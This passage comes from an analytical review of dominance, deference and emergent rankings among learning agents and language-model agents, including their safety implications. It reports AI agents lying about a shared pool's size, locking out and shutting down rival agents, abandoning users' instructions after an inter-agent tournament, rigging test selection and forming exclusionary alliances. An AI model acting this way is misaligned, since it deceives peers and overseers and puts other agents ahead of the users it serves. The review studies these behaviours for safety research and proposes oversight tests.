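The rest of the population can keep the host-guest convention as long as most hosts yield, because even the lowest-ranked visitor then does better by pressing. If a share q of the hosts press, that visitor averages 1 − q by pressing and 0.6 − 0.2q by yielding, so pressing is better when q is below one half. With ten bullies, 10 of its 19 possible hosts press, so it should yield on every visit.

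This calculation puts the breakdown at f = 0.76, but in the simulations it came near 0.7, where the top half of the population always pressed and the bottom half always yielded. The tenth agent may explain part of the difference. At f = 0.7, pressing is not quite always its best choice, but it does better by pressing if its opponents yield more than about 7% of the time. Random errors and incomplete learning could produce that much yielding.

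### Staying away from bullies

In the second version, ranks were still fixed, but agents learned whom to visit. The convention now survived at every value of f. The share of agents that became bullies peaked at about 20% when f was 0.7 and was about 15% when f was 0.9.

A weaker agent that visits a bully and presses gets nothing, so its weight for that bully only shrinks. After 200 rounds without a gain, that weight has fallen from 1 to 0.13. If each of the agent's other visits earns a reward of 1, its total weight rises from 19 to about 89 over the same period. The chance that it visits the bully then drops from 5.3% to 0.15%, apart from random errors. Each agent learns to stay away through its own losses, without needing warnings from others or an organised boycott.

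Partner choice also leads agents that would otherwise press at home to yield there. The fifth-ranked agent outranks 15 of the 19 others, so when meetings are random, most of its visitors are weaker. But when agents can choose, they learn to visit those they outrank, so its visitors come mostly from the four agents above it. It would lose fights with them, so it does better by yielding. This also explains why the population always settled on the host-guest convention once f passed 0.4. Almost every agent can find a weaker host to press against, so hosts learn to expect visitors that press.

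There were fewer bullies at very high f for a related reason. At f = 1, the top agent gets the same payoff whether a host yields or fights, so it stops being selective. The agents just below it then receive more visits from an opponent they can't beat, and they learn to yield as hosts.

### Whether a hierarchy formed

The abstract of *Avoiding the bullies* states that with partner choice "the competitive hierarchy never forms", but the results section reports that one does. The two statements seem to refer to different hierarchies. The abstract probably means that partner choice prevents the population from dividing into agents that always press and agents that always yield. The results describe who visits whom. At high f, each agent visits all those ranked below it about equally often, so the lowest-ranked agent receives visits from everyone and the top agent from almost no one.

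Under both meanings, the experimenters assigned the ranks before the first round, and the agents learned to act on them.

The pattern of visits could easily be mistaken for a dominance hierarchy. In an idealised version where all agents except the top one yield as hosts, nearly every contest takes place at the home of the lower-ranked agent, and the higher-ranked visitor wins. The win matrix would look almost linear, although the hosts yield to any visitor regardless of rank. The lowest-ranked agent is the exception because it has nobody below it to visit. If it spreads its visits evenly over the hosts that yield, it wins half of its contests with the second-ranked agent. Sending other low-ranked agents to visit high-ranked ones would also show that hosts yield regardless of rank.

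Higher-ranked agents earn less in this arrangement too. Every agent earns 1 point per round from its own visit, plus 0.4 points for each visitor it receives. The top agent therefore earns about 1.0 per round, the tenth about 1.3 and the lowest about 2.4. Lower-ranked agents also earned more in the simulations because they attracted more visitors, whereas bullies had earned the most when meetings were random.

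### When payoff determines rank

In the third version, Foley and colleagues recalculated ranks every 1,000 rounds from agents' accumulated payoffs. Agents that yielded as hosts drew many visitors, earned a lot and rose in rank. Near the top, they could win fights and learned to press at home. Visitors then learned to avoid them, so their income fell and they dropped in rank until they went back to yielding. In DomWorld, by contrast, an agent's success makes further success more likely.

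These cycles began at the same threshold of f = 0.4 and became shorter as f increased. In the group of 20, each agent spent close to 5% of the time in each rank. Some mostly moved around the middle ranks, while others swung between the top and bottom, because only an agent at the bottom could accumulate enough to reach the top. The host-guest convention persisted throughout. About 11% of contests were fights, compared with 31% when ranks were fixed and meetings were random. With changing ranks, fights occurred mostly because visitors had to discover which hosts had become aggressive.

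All agents earned the same over the long run, but at any given moment they were unequal. A clear ranking over 1,000 rounds would therefore disappear in an average over a million rounds.

### What avoidance depends on

The cycles occur only when yielding has a positive payoff. When Foley and colleagues subtracted 0.4 or more from every payoff before calculating the ranks, being a popular host no longer helped an agent rise. Ranks then changed irregularly instead of cycling, although the convention survived. In Chicken Coop, an agent loses 2 points by yielding. If agents there could choose their opponents and payoff determined their strength, the agents that others sought out as easy targets would probably fall further in rank.

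Agents must also be able to change partners fast enough. With fixed ranks, even very slow learning about partners preserved the convention. But when ranks could change, slower learning made the cycles longer, and some lasted longer than the simulation's million rounds. Foley and colleagues suggest that this could be why the rich often stay rich in societies where people can, in principle, change their contacts.

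It is less certain that neural networks would isolate bullies in the same way. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, agents use a separate network to choose partners, much as Foley and colleagues' agents have separate weights for visits. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) analyses a fixed rule under which an agent keeps its partner only if both have cooperated. If half the population always cooperates and half never does, an agent that always cooperates has a 50% chance of facing a cooperator in the first round, 75% in the second and 87.5% in the third, while an agent that never cooperates stays at 50%. Partner choice can therefore reward cooperation among these learners too, but both studies use the prisoner's dilemma, where yielding to an aggressor is never the best reply.

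Avoidance hurts a bully only if the bully needs other agents. In Foley and colleagues' model, all income comes from meetings, so an agent without visitors loses part of its earnings, but an agent that guards a patch of apples gains when others stay away. Foley and colleagues acknowledge that they assume bullies can't put up obstacles that change the game for everyone else, whereas agents in the commons experiment did so by guarding single entrances.

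## Status and deference among language models

The agents in Chicken Coop and SocDom change their policies as they win and lose. In most experiments on status among language models, by contrast, the models' weights, which are the numbers they acquired in training, stay fixed. A model's output also depends on the text in its prompt. If a model yields more often in round ten than in round one, it does so because its prompt now includes the earlier rounds, and the change does not carry over to a new conversation.

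A language model may also defer for reasons unrelated to any contest. It has learned from human text, in which juniors often give way to seniors, and its developers have usually trained it to follow instructions and be helpful, which may make it agreeable. It may therefore yield at the first meeting because its prompt contains the words "junior trainee", whereas a hen that yields to another has usually lost to her before.

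Garcia Segura and colleagues trained small language models against each other, but only in pairs, which can form a dominance relation but not a ranking. The studies in this section use larger groups or more varied conditions, but none trains the models.

### Seniors and juniors

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, adapts an experiment that the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues published in 1972. Berger's team paired Air Force personnel of equal rank but told them that their ranks differed. Each person judged whether a pattern contained more black or more white, saw the partner's answer and could then change their own. Supposed rank influenced who deferred, although rank has nothing to do with judging patterns.

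Barkett used language models instead of people and film reviews instead of patterns. Each model rated a review from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive), read a description of its partner, saw both ratings and gave a final one. A model counted as deferring if its rating moved by more than 0.01 towards the partner's first rating. In the final prompt, Barkett encouraged this by telling the models that it was legitimate and valuable to consider the partner's judgement.

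Some pairs consisted of two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. Others combined GPT-4.1-nano with GPT-3.5-turbo, which is older and weaker. In some conditions, one model was a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a junior trainee. Barkett mentions 50 trials per condition in the methods chapter, but the results come from 497 to 499 trials per condition, 2,989 in total.

| Pair | Labels | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
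|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-nano | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-3.5-turbo | First senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-3.5-turbo | First junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

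Between identical models, the labels produced a gap of 35 percentage points. In mixed pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in 74% to 78% of trials whatever the labels, and the stronger model deferred just as often, except when it had the senior label. Barkett concludes that differences in capability dominate status, but if the weaker model were yielding to the stronger one's ability, there should also be a gap in the pairs without labels, and there is none. It is also unclear how either model could have recognised the other's ability. The partner prompts printed in the thesis never name the other model, so apart from any labels, each model had only a single number by which to judge the other.

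A simpler explanation is that the mixed pairs disagreed more often. A model can defer only if the two first ratings differ, but the deference rate is a share of all trials, including those in which the first ratings matched. Two copies of one model probably give the same first rating more often than two different models do.

Barkett doesn't report how often the first ratings differed, but the confidence intervals provide some indirect evidence. For two copies with equal labels, the gap in deference was 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.0. If each copy had decided whether to move independently of the other, the interval would have been about 12 points wide. The much narrower interval means that in about 98% of trials, either both copies moved or neither did, as one would expect if they moved towards each other whenever they disagreed and had nothing to change when they agreed.

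If so, the two copies disagreed in about 44% of trials with equal labels and in about 60% when one was labelled senior and the other junior. The labels themselves could have caused the extra disagreement, because the models' instructions already included them when the models gave their first ratings. Mixed pairs would have disagreed in 75% to 80% of trials. Recalculating the deference rates using only trials with different first ratings would test this explanation.

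The senior label still had a clear effect on GPT-4.1-nano. The interval for that condition implies that the senior copy almost never changed its rating unless the junior did too. The senior copy therefore kept its rating in more than half of the trials in which the junior gave way. The junior label had little visible effect, since GPT-4.1-nano deferred to GPT-3.5-turbo about as often when it was labeled junior as when it was labeled equal.

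GPT-3.5-turbo continued to defer even when labeled the senior. Barkett suggests that an implicit sense of relative ability overrode the label, but such labels may have no effect on GPT-3.5-turbo, whichever model it is paired with. Pairing two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, one senior and one junior, would distinguish these explanations, but the experiment did not include such a pair.

The wording of the labels also mattered. In a pilot study, the labels gave only credentials, such as degrees and years of experience, and the gap was a statistically insignificant 6 points. The 35-point gap appeared after Barkett rewrote the labels to state whose judgement took precedence. Barkett infers that the models respond mainly to instructions and much less to social cues. A senior model that keeps its rating with the rewritten labels may just be doing what its prompt implies.

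Barkett's experiment also did not test whether status in one area carries over to an unrelated one, as military rank did among people in the 1972 study. The labels described expertise in rating reviews, which was the task itself, so the experiment does not support Barkett's conclusion that language models show no such transfer.

The thesis supports only the claim that an explicit statement of rank can make one small model hold on to its answer in one kind of task. It cannot show a dominance relation, because every trial used new copies with no memory of earlier trials. Mutual deference of around 75% isn't a dominance relation either, because two models that each move towards the other's rating are compromising, much like two doves in the game of Chicken.

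### Bosses and kings

Barkett's senior models had a title but no power to impose their rating on anyone. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent power over a shared resource and also tested whether the agent's title mattered. The design follows a laboratory experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with people.

Four copies of the same language model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, an ordinary agent can take up to $30, in steps of $3. The remainder then doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but if less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends. An agent that takes z dollars earns

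z/3 + (amount left in the pool)/4.

Taking another $3 gains an agent $1 and costs it $0.75 through its share of the pool. It therefore always earns more in a single round by taking more, although the group loses $2. Over several rounds, agents earn more by holding back, because a full pool refills completely if they take no more than $60 in total.

Borah compared four versions of the game. In the first, all four agents are citizens with equal rights and choose at the same time. In the second, one agent is a boss, who sees what the three workers took and then takes up to $30. In the third, a king also chooses last but can take everything the three peasants leave. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool to the peasants, who can't check it. The table combines Borah's results for six models, each with five runs per version.

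| Version | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Average rounds survived | Leader's average share of what the others left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal citizens | 27 of 30 | 11.5 | – |
| Boss | 14 of 30 | 8.2 | 31% |
| King | 7 of 30 | 4.5 | 56% |
| King who announces the pool | 4 of 30 | 3.8 | 65% |

Across the eleven models that Borah tested, the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than with equal citizens, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who announced the pool. The models differed widely. The pool survived every run with a boss for both GPT-4o and GPT-5, but GPT-4o's also survived every run with an ordinary king, while GPT-5's survived none with a king.

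Borah set the models to choose their most probable output each time, so repeated runs can be almost identical and provide less evidence than independent runs would. For example, all five runs of Llama-3.3-70B with an ordinary king gave the same results on every measure in the main table. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the confidence intervals around each model's five runs.

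Judging from Borah's figures, the peasants in those five runs took $15 each in the first round and left $75, of which the king took $60. The remaining $15 doubled to only $30. In the second round the king took nothing, but the peasants took $27 between them, and the pool collapsed. A boss could have taken at most $30 in the first round, which would have left $45 to grow to $90.

Taking so much was bad for the king too. Suppose the peasants take $15 each in every round. A king that also takes $15 keeps the pool full and earns $20 per round, and if it takes everything in the last round, it ends up with $245. A king that takes all $75 in the first round earns $25. GPT-4o-mini's kings came close to this. They took $72.60 on average in the first round, which ended the game, and earned about $25. That was more than their own peasants earned, but only about a tenth of the $258 or so that each of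 the model's equal citizens earned over 12 rounds.

The models seemed to understand the problem when Borah asked about it separately. All six scored between 92% and 96% on questions where they had to choose between taking the maximum immediately and following a sustainable strategy that yielded more over several rounds. GPT-4o-mini also calculated a sustainable amount correctly every time, yet its pool collapsed almost at once when it played as king.

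Borah attributes the collapses mainly to the leaders. Across the eleven models, the pool survived for fewer rounds when the leader took a larger share (correlation −0.86). Part of this correlation follows from the rules, because a king who takes nearly everything ends the game in that round. Some subordinates also overused the pool. Under an ordinary king, o4-mini's peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round. When o4-mini played as equal citizens without a leader, the pool survived in only two of five runs.

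Borah repeated the third version with neutral names, such as "Agent D" for the king, to test whether the word "king" was responsible. GPT-4o-mini's pool still collapsed in all five runs, and GPT-4o's still survived in all five. The leaders also took almost the same shares as before. In these two models, the rules were enough to produce the behaviour. In Barkett's experiment, by contrast, the models had the same options and differed only in the wording of their prompts.

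Borah also compares the models' first round with human play. Human kings took $18.16 on average, GPT-4o's took $17.40 and o3's took $12.60, while Llama's took $60. But the people played only one round, so they had no future income to protect, whereas the models played 12. A model that took as much as a human king was therefore not necessarily as restrained.

When kings could announce the size of the pool, they gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most models understated it, which could lead the peasants to take less and leave more for the king. GPT-4o's kings misreported it in every round, and only three of its five pools survived.

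The king's power came entirely from the rules. The king always chose last, and no peasant could challenge its right to take the remainder, so the peasants never had the chance to learn to yield. A king in this game may be rich and powerful without having a dominance relation with anyone, and its rank would be the same if it took nothing.

### Authority among villagers

In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a village of 18 language-model agents for 30 rounds. They were testing ideas from the Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong, who described rural society as circles of obligation that weaken with social distance. Two families had six members each, and the other six agents had no family. The researchers did not decide in advance which agents would become influential.

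In each round, the agents form communities based on their existing ties. Within a community, agents make speeches, and each can propose how it and up to three others should divide their labour among three resources. Each agent then makes its own decision, and none has the right to command another. The community pools what its members produce and distributes it according to their preferences.

Ji and colleagues measured an agent's "decision authority" by how closely other agents' labour matched what it proposed to them. An agent that made no proposals to others scored 0. They found that authority remained unequal and that the number of proposals an agent made was by far the strongest predictor of its authority. Adding this number to their model raised the share of variation the model explained from about 10% to 70%. They concluded that agents gain authority by setting the agenda.

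The definition partly guarantees this result. Suppose half the agents make no proposals to others and score 0 for authority, while the other half make some and score 0.4 on average. Authority and the number of proposals would be correlated even if the proposals had not influenced any agent.

A close match does not establish influence either. If A proposes that B spend 60% of its time on the first resource and B does so, A scores well, even if B had already been doing so for ten rounds. This problem is serious here because the agents' division of labour soon became stable and therefore easy to predict. Measuring influence would require rerunning a round from the same starting point without A's proposal and checking whether B chose differently.

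Ji and colleagues removed the parts of the program that agents used to interpret one another's behaviour, judge it morally and update their ties. With DeepSeek-V3, average authority fell by 70%, from 0.186 to 0.056. But the share of proposals that agents addressed to others also fell by about 68%, from 44% to 14%, so most of the drop in authority may reflect fewer proposals to others. With Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, authority fell by 39% although this share hardly changed, which is better evidence that the removed parts affected how closely agents' choices matched the proposals they received.

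The researchers also ran this comparison with GPT-4o-mini, but its figures in the main table are identical to DeepSeek-V3's on every numerical measure, in most cases to the third decimal place. Separate runs of two different models are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so the table can't count as independent confirmation from three models.

Ji and colleagues provide only weak evidence for a lasting ranking of individual agents. They call the authority durable because its distribution stayed uneven from round to round, but the distribution would look the same if a different agent came out on top each time. In a further analysis, they included each agent's past authority as a predictor of its current authority, and its effect was not statistically significant in any of the four versions.

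No agent started with a rank, but the researchers set many of the conditions from which ranks could form. They assigned the families, the initial ties and the skills, and their preset conditions included a "kinship protection floor", which presumably keeps ties within a family from becoming too weak. In the prompts, they repeatedly reminded agents of their family membership. They also told each agent to rate others' actions for respect and for attempts to command or submit, and to plan its next round with its "allies" and "adversaries" in mind.

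It is hard to tell how much of the family structure emerged, because proposals stay within a community and communities form along ties that the researchers had partly set in advance. When all agents had the same balanced skills, only 6.9% of proposals went from one family to the other, compared with about 24% expected if agents had addressed one another at random. Ji and colleagues also found that, with balanced skills, family members with strong ties had more authority, but this effect shrank by four-fifths and was no longer significant once they accounted for the number of proposals.

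Even genuine influence in this village would differ from dominance, because an agent that follows a proposal gives up nothing that the proposer wanted for itself and may benefit from better coordination. The paper describes some agents as "Hawks" and others as "Doves", but these terms refer to styles of negotiation rather than to pressing or yielding in a contest. Hawks often set the agenda and defend their family's interests, while Doves try to improve relations between groups.

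### How to test for a ranking that emerged

In a more direct test, six copies of one language model would repeatedly play Chicken in pairs. The copies would have arbitrary names, and their prompts would not mention rank, family or expertise. Each copy would see a record of its own past contests. The experimenter would log which copy pressed and which yielded, then apply the usual tests for settled pairs and linearity.

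The copies would first need to play without any record of earlier contests, to show how readily the model yields to a stranger. If its training has made it very agreeable, all six might play dove every time, and no dominance relations would form. If a copy called "Agent A" played hawk more often than one called "Agent F" from the first contest, the names would be influencing the result.

Because the weights stay fixed, everything the copies learn about one another is in their records, which researchers can edit in ways they can't edit the memories of hens. If A dominates B because of their past contests, swapping their records, with the names adjusted to match, should reverse the relation, and deleting the records should end it. If A stays on top in both cases, the ranking comes from something else, such as A's name or position in the prompt.

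The records could also show whether the model's defeats by one opponent change how it behaves towards others. An experimenter could give a copy an invented history of defeats by B and then match it with C, which it has never met. If it yields to C more often than a copy with no history does, the model shows a loser effect within the conversation. The experimenter could also give other copies the same number of defeats, spread across several opponents, to test whether the model treats defeat as information about one rival or about itself.

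Training the models would make the experiment more like Chicken Coop. If Garcia Segura and colleagues' method were extended to six models that can see which opponent they are facing, each model's weights would change with its wins and losses. The experimenter could then delete the conversation records and check whether the models still formed the same ranking based on their weights alone.

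## What rankings among agents mean for safety

A developer can test every agent separately and still not know how they will rank, because dominance relations exist only between agents. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) calls a property of a group an emergent systemic risk if it cannot be found by evaluating single models, arises from how the models interact, and makes the system less safe, reliable or accountable. An emergent ranking always meets the first two conditions. It is less clear whether it meets the third, because a settled order also prevents fights.

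### The case for a ranking

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, describes an experiment in which three copies of one model had incompatible tasks. Each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. All the models tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out and shut down one another's programs. With two older models, most of the 120 four-hour runs ended by force or never settled.

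In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. A settled order of priority would probably have avoided most of this waste, just as a dominance relation in Chicken lets two agents avoid fights, though the subordinate still loses by yielding.

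Agents can also reach a truce without a ranking, as they did in 98% of the translation runs with Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's newer models. And appointing a leader doesn't guarantee coordination. When Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a computer game, making one agent the chief executive made little difference, and the games were bad under every form of organisation.

A ranking can also make a group more predictable. If six agents form a linear hierarchy, an operator who knows the order can predict the result of all 15 pairings. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler arrangement for agents with identical goals, in which one announces what it will do and the others follow. The leader has no reason to lie, and the followers have no reason to deviate. Agents in a contest have different goals, so they may have reason to do either. Borah's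 kings, for example, usually gave a false figure when they announced the size of the shared pool.

The predictions also hold only among agents that learned the same order. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. When paired, the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for models without this training. Rankings could conflict in the same way. If the top agents from two Chicken Coop populations met, they would probably fight until one learned to yield, because each would have learned to press against everyone.

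Rachum and colleagues also hypothesise that the decisions of agents built on large AI models might be easier to interpret and correct if the agents had to balance rivalries within their group against pressure to produce good results, as people in a working group do. Human operators might then recognise the agents' way of making decisions as similar to their own.

Chicken Coop does not test this hypothesis, because its agents have no shared task and no operator who tries to understand or correct them. Rachum and colleagues cite a study in which people found agents with an explicit hierarchy more fluent and trustworthy to work with, but the designers had assigned that hierarchy, and people can trust a system that they misunderstand. A familiar pattern might even mislead operators. If they see one agent regularly yield to another, they may assume that the second knows more, although rank in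 Chicken Coop appears to be arbitrary.

A direct test would compare groups of agents doing the same work with and without an emergent ranking. To measure interpretability, operators would read each group's logs and predict what it would do next. They would then issue a correction, and the experimenter would count how many agents followed it. The two results might differ, since a group could be easy to predict because it ignores instructions.

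### Grading the evidence of harm

Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome in which at least one agent could do better without another doing worse. A settled dominance relation in Chicken is not conflict under this definition, because the subordinate can gain only at the dominant agent's expense. Someone who checks only for conflict in this sense may therefore miss harm caused by a ranking.

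The table grades the evidence for five possible harms. "Strong" means several experiments found the effect, "moderate" means one experiment tested it directly, and "weak" means experiments found a similar effect that has other plausible explanations. The grades apply to simulations, because none of this evidence comes from a measured ranking in a deployed system.

| Possible harm | If people assign the rank or advantage | If the ranking emerges |
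|---|---|---|
| One agent takes most of a shared resource | Strong | Weak |
| Agents follow rank when the lower-ranked agent is right | Strong | None |
| The order survives the replacement of agents | Follows from the design | Moderate |
| Agents learn to seek rank | None | None |
| Deference to another agent overrides an operator's instruction | Weak | Weak |

### Taking most of a shared resource

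Hammond and colleagues warn that AI agents managing common resources could leave those resources accessible only to a few powerful actors. This is a forecast, but parts of it have occurred in several simulations. In Borah's experiments, rules that gave one agent power over a shared pool reduced the group's total payoff by up to 73.5% compared with groups of equal agents.

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the agents more room to create an advantage themselves. Three language-model agents, A, B and C, shared one processor. Each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours of processor time cost $30 an hour, and the next 24 cost $150 an hour. Each agent started with $180, exactly enough for its first stage at the low price, and received $500 for finishing that stage.

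The agents queued in the order A, B, C. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front. In four of six trials, A used this option after its first stage, and it never chose B. When the option was free, A and C tended to put each other first until they had used all 20 cheap hours. Both finished their jobs, but B did not. In some logs, A described its choice as creating an ally.

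Huang and colleagues count this as a failure, but the set-up didn't allow all three jobs to be completed. Together they needed 30 cheap hours, more than were available, and no agent could pay $600 for a second stage at the high price. Under the original queue, the first stages would have used 18 cheap hours and left too few for any second stage, so no job would have been completed. The alliance completed two, the most possible. When using the option cost $80, the researchers saw fewer failures of this kind, but only A finished both stages in the pattern they describe.

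The experiment shows that language models can, without being instructed to, form an alliance that excludes a third agent. It doesn't show that A dominated B, because A always started first and B had no opportunity to contest A's choice. Varying the starting order would show whether A had any advantage beyond starting first.

Agents of equal rank can also exhaust a shared resource. Hammond and colleagues report results from GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. An experiment testing whether rankings cause harm therefore needs a comparison group of unranked agents.

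### Following the wrong agent

The evidence is clearest for ranks that people assign as labels. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that authority labels made models more likely to choose the endorsed answer, whether it was right or wrong. In *Belief in Authority* (2026), the same bias appeared when the researchers controlled the content of the conversation, so the role labels must have caused it. Agents in authoritative roles kept their positions, while the others were more flexible. Barkett's senior model likewise kept its rating more often than the junior model did.

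Huang and colleagues also observed the effect in planning. After they introduced a sign of authority, agents later in the process abandoned plans that met the required standards and adopted the apparent authority's position.

Groups can also ignore a correct member when nobody has a higher rank. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. In 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent given all the facts was right almost every time. So when a ranked group makes a bad decision, its rank order may not be the reason.

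None of these studies tested whether an agent that has learned to yield over resources also yields on questions of fact. If it does, the harm would depend on how well rank matches accuracy. Suppose two agents answer yes-or-no questions independently, one with 80% accuracy and the other with 60%, and the subordinate agent defers whenever they disagree. Their joint answer is right 80% of the time if the more accurate agent is dominant, and 60% of the time if the less accurate one is. If rank is unrelated to accuracy, the expected accuracy is 70%, the same as choosing one of the two agents at random.

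*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* recommends giving an agent extra weight only when evidence, such as its past reliability on the task, supports doing so. An emergent ranking doesn't provide this evidence. Even in SocDom, where rank closely follows fighting ability, the strongest agent may not have the best answer.

### An order that outlasts its members

The Chicken Coop transplant experiment is direct evidence that an emergent hierarchy can survive the replacement of most agents. An operator who removes a dominant agent may therefore not end the hierarchy, because the replacement may take the same rank.

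Applying this result to language models with fixed weights is an extrapolation. The order would have to persist in the agents' conversation records, shared notes or names. An operator who replaced every agent but kept the shared notes might preserve the order by accident.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) discusses an experiment in which copies of one language model had to agree on names, and infers that a small group may set conventions for a whole population. That would give the group influence, but it would not show that the group wins contests. Hammond and colleagues cite reinforcement-learning agents that switched between conventions when effective coordination required it, even when switching served their own objectives somewhat less well.

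### Agents that want to be on top

Agents in Chicken Coop earn more at higher ranks, but this does not mean rank is their goal. An agent that seeks rank would accept a worse result now to improve its position, or try to improve its position even if that brought no reward.

Rachum and colleagues suggest, as a topic for future research, that agents which take their opponents' learning into account might develop strategies for raising their own rank. For example, agent A might consider how to behave so that agent B learns to place it higher. The closest result so far comes from Garcia Segura and colleagues, who trained a language model to steer a single opponent into yielding. However, the model's reward came from the game's payoffs, and it had no wider ranking to climb.

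Barkett warns that models seeking status might deceive others, put their standing ahead of a shared goal or resist interventions that threaten it. But his experiment measured how models responded to labels he had given them. No model could raise its own status, so the results do not show that any model would try to. The agents in Anthropic's translation experiment fought for control of a shared machine, but they needed it to complete their assigned tasks.

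An experimenter could let agents buy a visible title before a series of contests. In one version the title would have no effect, and in another it would give its holder priority later. Agents that bought the title only in the second version would be treating rank as a means to reward. If they also bought it in the first, the experimenter would still need to check that they understood the title had no effect and weren't just imitating the way people write about titles.

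### When an operator says one thing and another agent gets its way

In several of Anthropic's translation runs, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to decide which language the program should use. The losing agents accepted the result and stopped following their users' instructions. The eventual winner, which was working in Rust, had looked for tests that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust.

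The program could not be entirely in three languages at once, so at least two of the three instructions had to fail. But the users did not choose the tournament that decided which ones. In other runs, agents that reached a truce asked a human to intervene. The tournament was a one-time agreement, so it is only weak evidence that an agent with a lasting subordinate role would put another agent ahead of its user.

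METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside evaluator's report on an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. It describes coordinators, one of which sent roughly 10% of all work assignments during its active periods. This is evidence of leadership, but accepting an assignment does not establish dominance, especially when the agents share an objective.

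Deference could also help an operator. If the other agents reliably follow the top agent, a correction to that agent may reach the whole group. But a mistaken or malicious instruction would spread the same way, and a correction given only to a low-ranked agent might not reach the others.

### An example: purchasing agents with one budget

Suppose six purchasing agents, A to F, each buy for a different department and share a weekly budget. Sometimes two of them place orders when the remaining money covers only one. Each of the two can keep its order or withdraw it. If both keep their orders, the payment system blocks both until a manager decides. If only one withdraws, the other gets the money.

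If a blocked order is worse for an agent than withdrawing its request, the agents are in a game of Chicken, and dominance relations can form. If withdrawing is worse, both agents do better to keep their requests, and the managers will face constant disputes instead.

Total spending would not reveal a ranking among the departments' agents, because some departments need more than others. For every conflict between two orders, the company should log the amounts, the money left, the agents' places in any queue, their messages and instructions, and which agent kept its request. Someone other than the agents should judge how urgent each order was. The company should also compare the requests with the departments' own lists of needs, because an agent that expects to lose may stop asking.

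The urgency ratings matter because an agent can look dominant when its orders are just more urgent. Suppose A and F have 40 conflicts, and the agent with the more urgent order always keeps its request while the other withdraws. If A's order is more urgent in 32 of them, A keeps its request in 80% of the conflicts and F in 20%. The difference of 0.60 exceeds the threshold of 0.55 that Rachum and colleagues use, so the pair would count as settled even though neither agent dominates the other. If A were dominant, it would also keep its request in most of the eight conflicts in which F's order was more urgent. The company could simulate more conflicts of this kind, with invented orders and no real money.

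A company with six agents could correct for urgency, then check each of the 15 pairs for a settled dominance relation and count the cycles. A company with only four agents would need several independent runs to show a tendency towards linear order, because groups that small often form a linear order by chance.

If the test finds a linear ranking from A to F, swapping the names of A and F in the simulation would show whether the ranking depends on individual recognition. Their memories, departments and places in the queue would stay the same. If the ranking does depend on recognition, B, C, D and E would mistake A for F and press against it while A kept pressing against them, so their orders would be blocked. The same four agents would yield to F while F also yielded to them, so money would go unclaimed. Eight of the 15 pairs would therefore no longer work as before. If nothing changed, the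 ranking would probably depend on something the swap left in place, such as the queue or the departments.

The company could test whether the ranking outlasts its members by replacing A with a new copy that has no memory. If the copy soon wins the same conflicts under the name A, the company could repeat the trial with a copy named G. If G has to establish its own place in the ranking, A's rank was attached to its name, and replacing a dominant agent in the real system without changing its name might achieve little.

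Rotating priority would change the outcome and could also show whether the old ranking persists. Each week, a different agent would have first claim on the budget, and the others would follow in a fixed rotation. If all the agents respected the rotation, every conflict would have a clear winner and each agent would come first one week in six. But an urgent order might have to wait for weeks, so the company would need an exception based on the independent urgency ratings. If F repeatedly gave up its first claim to A even when F's order was more urgent, the old ranking would still be affecting F's behaviour.

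The payment system should enforce the rotation and prevent agents from transferring their turns. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the power to move another agent forward made the alliance possible. Huang and colleagues also found that telling agents to behave fairly was often insufficient if unfair behaviour still benefited them. A guaranteed minimum for each department would limit the harm even if the company never detected a ranking, but it must be large enough to be useful. Dividing the 20 cheap processor hours equally would have given each agent six hours and 40 minutes, enough for the first stage of its job but not the second.

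The company could also test whether deference overrides instructions. In the simulation, a manager would tell E to buy fire extinguishers and not to withdraw the order. E would face B, to which it usually yields, in half the trials and an unfamiliar agent in the other half, with the same orders and budget. If E withdrew more often against B, its deference would be overriding the manager's instruction. The payment system should then block cancellation of such orders unless the manager approves, even if all the agents agree.
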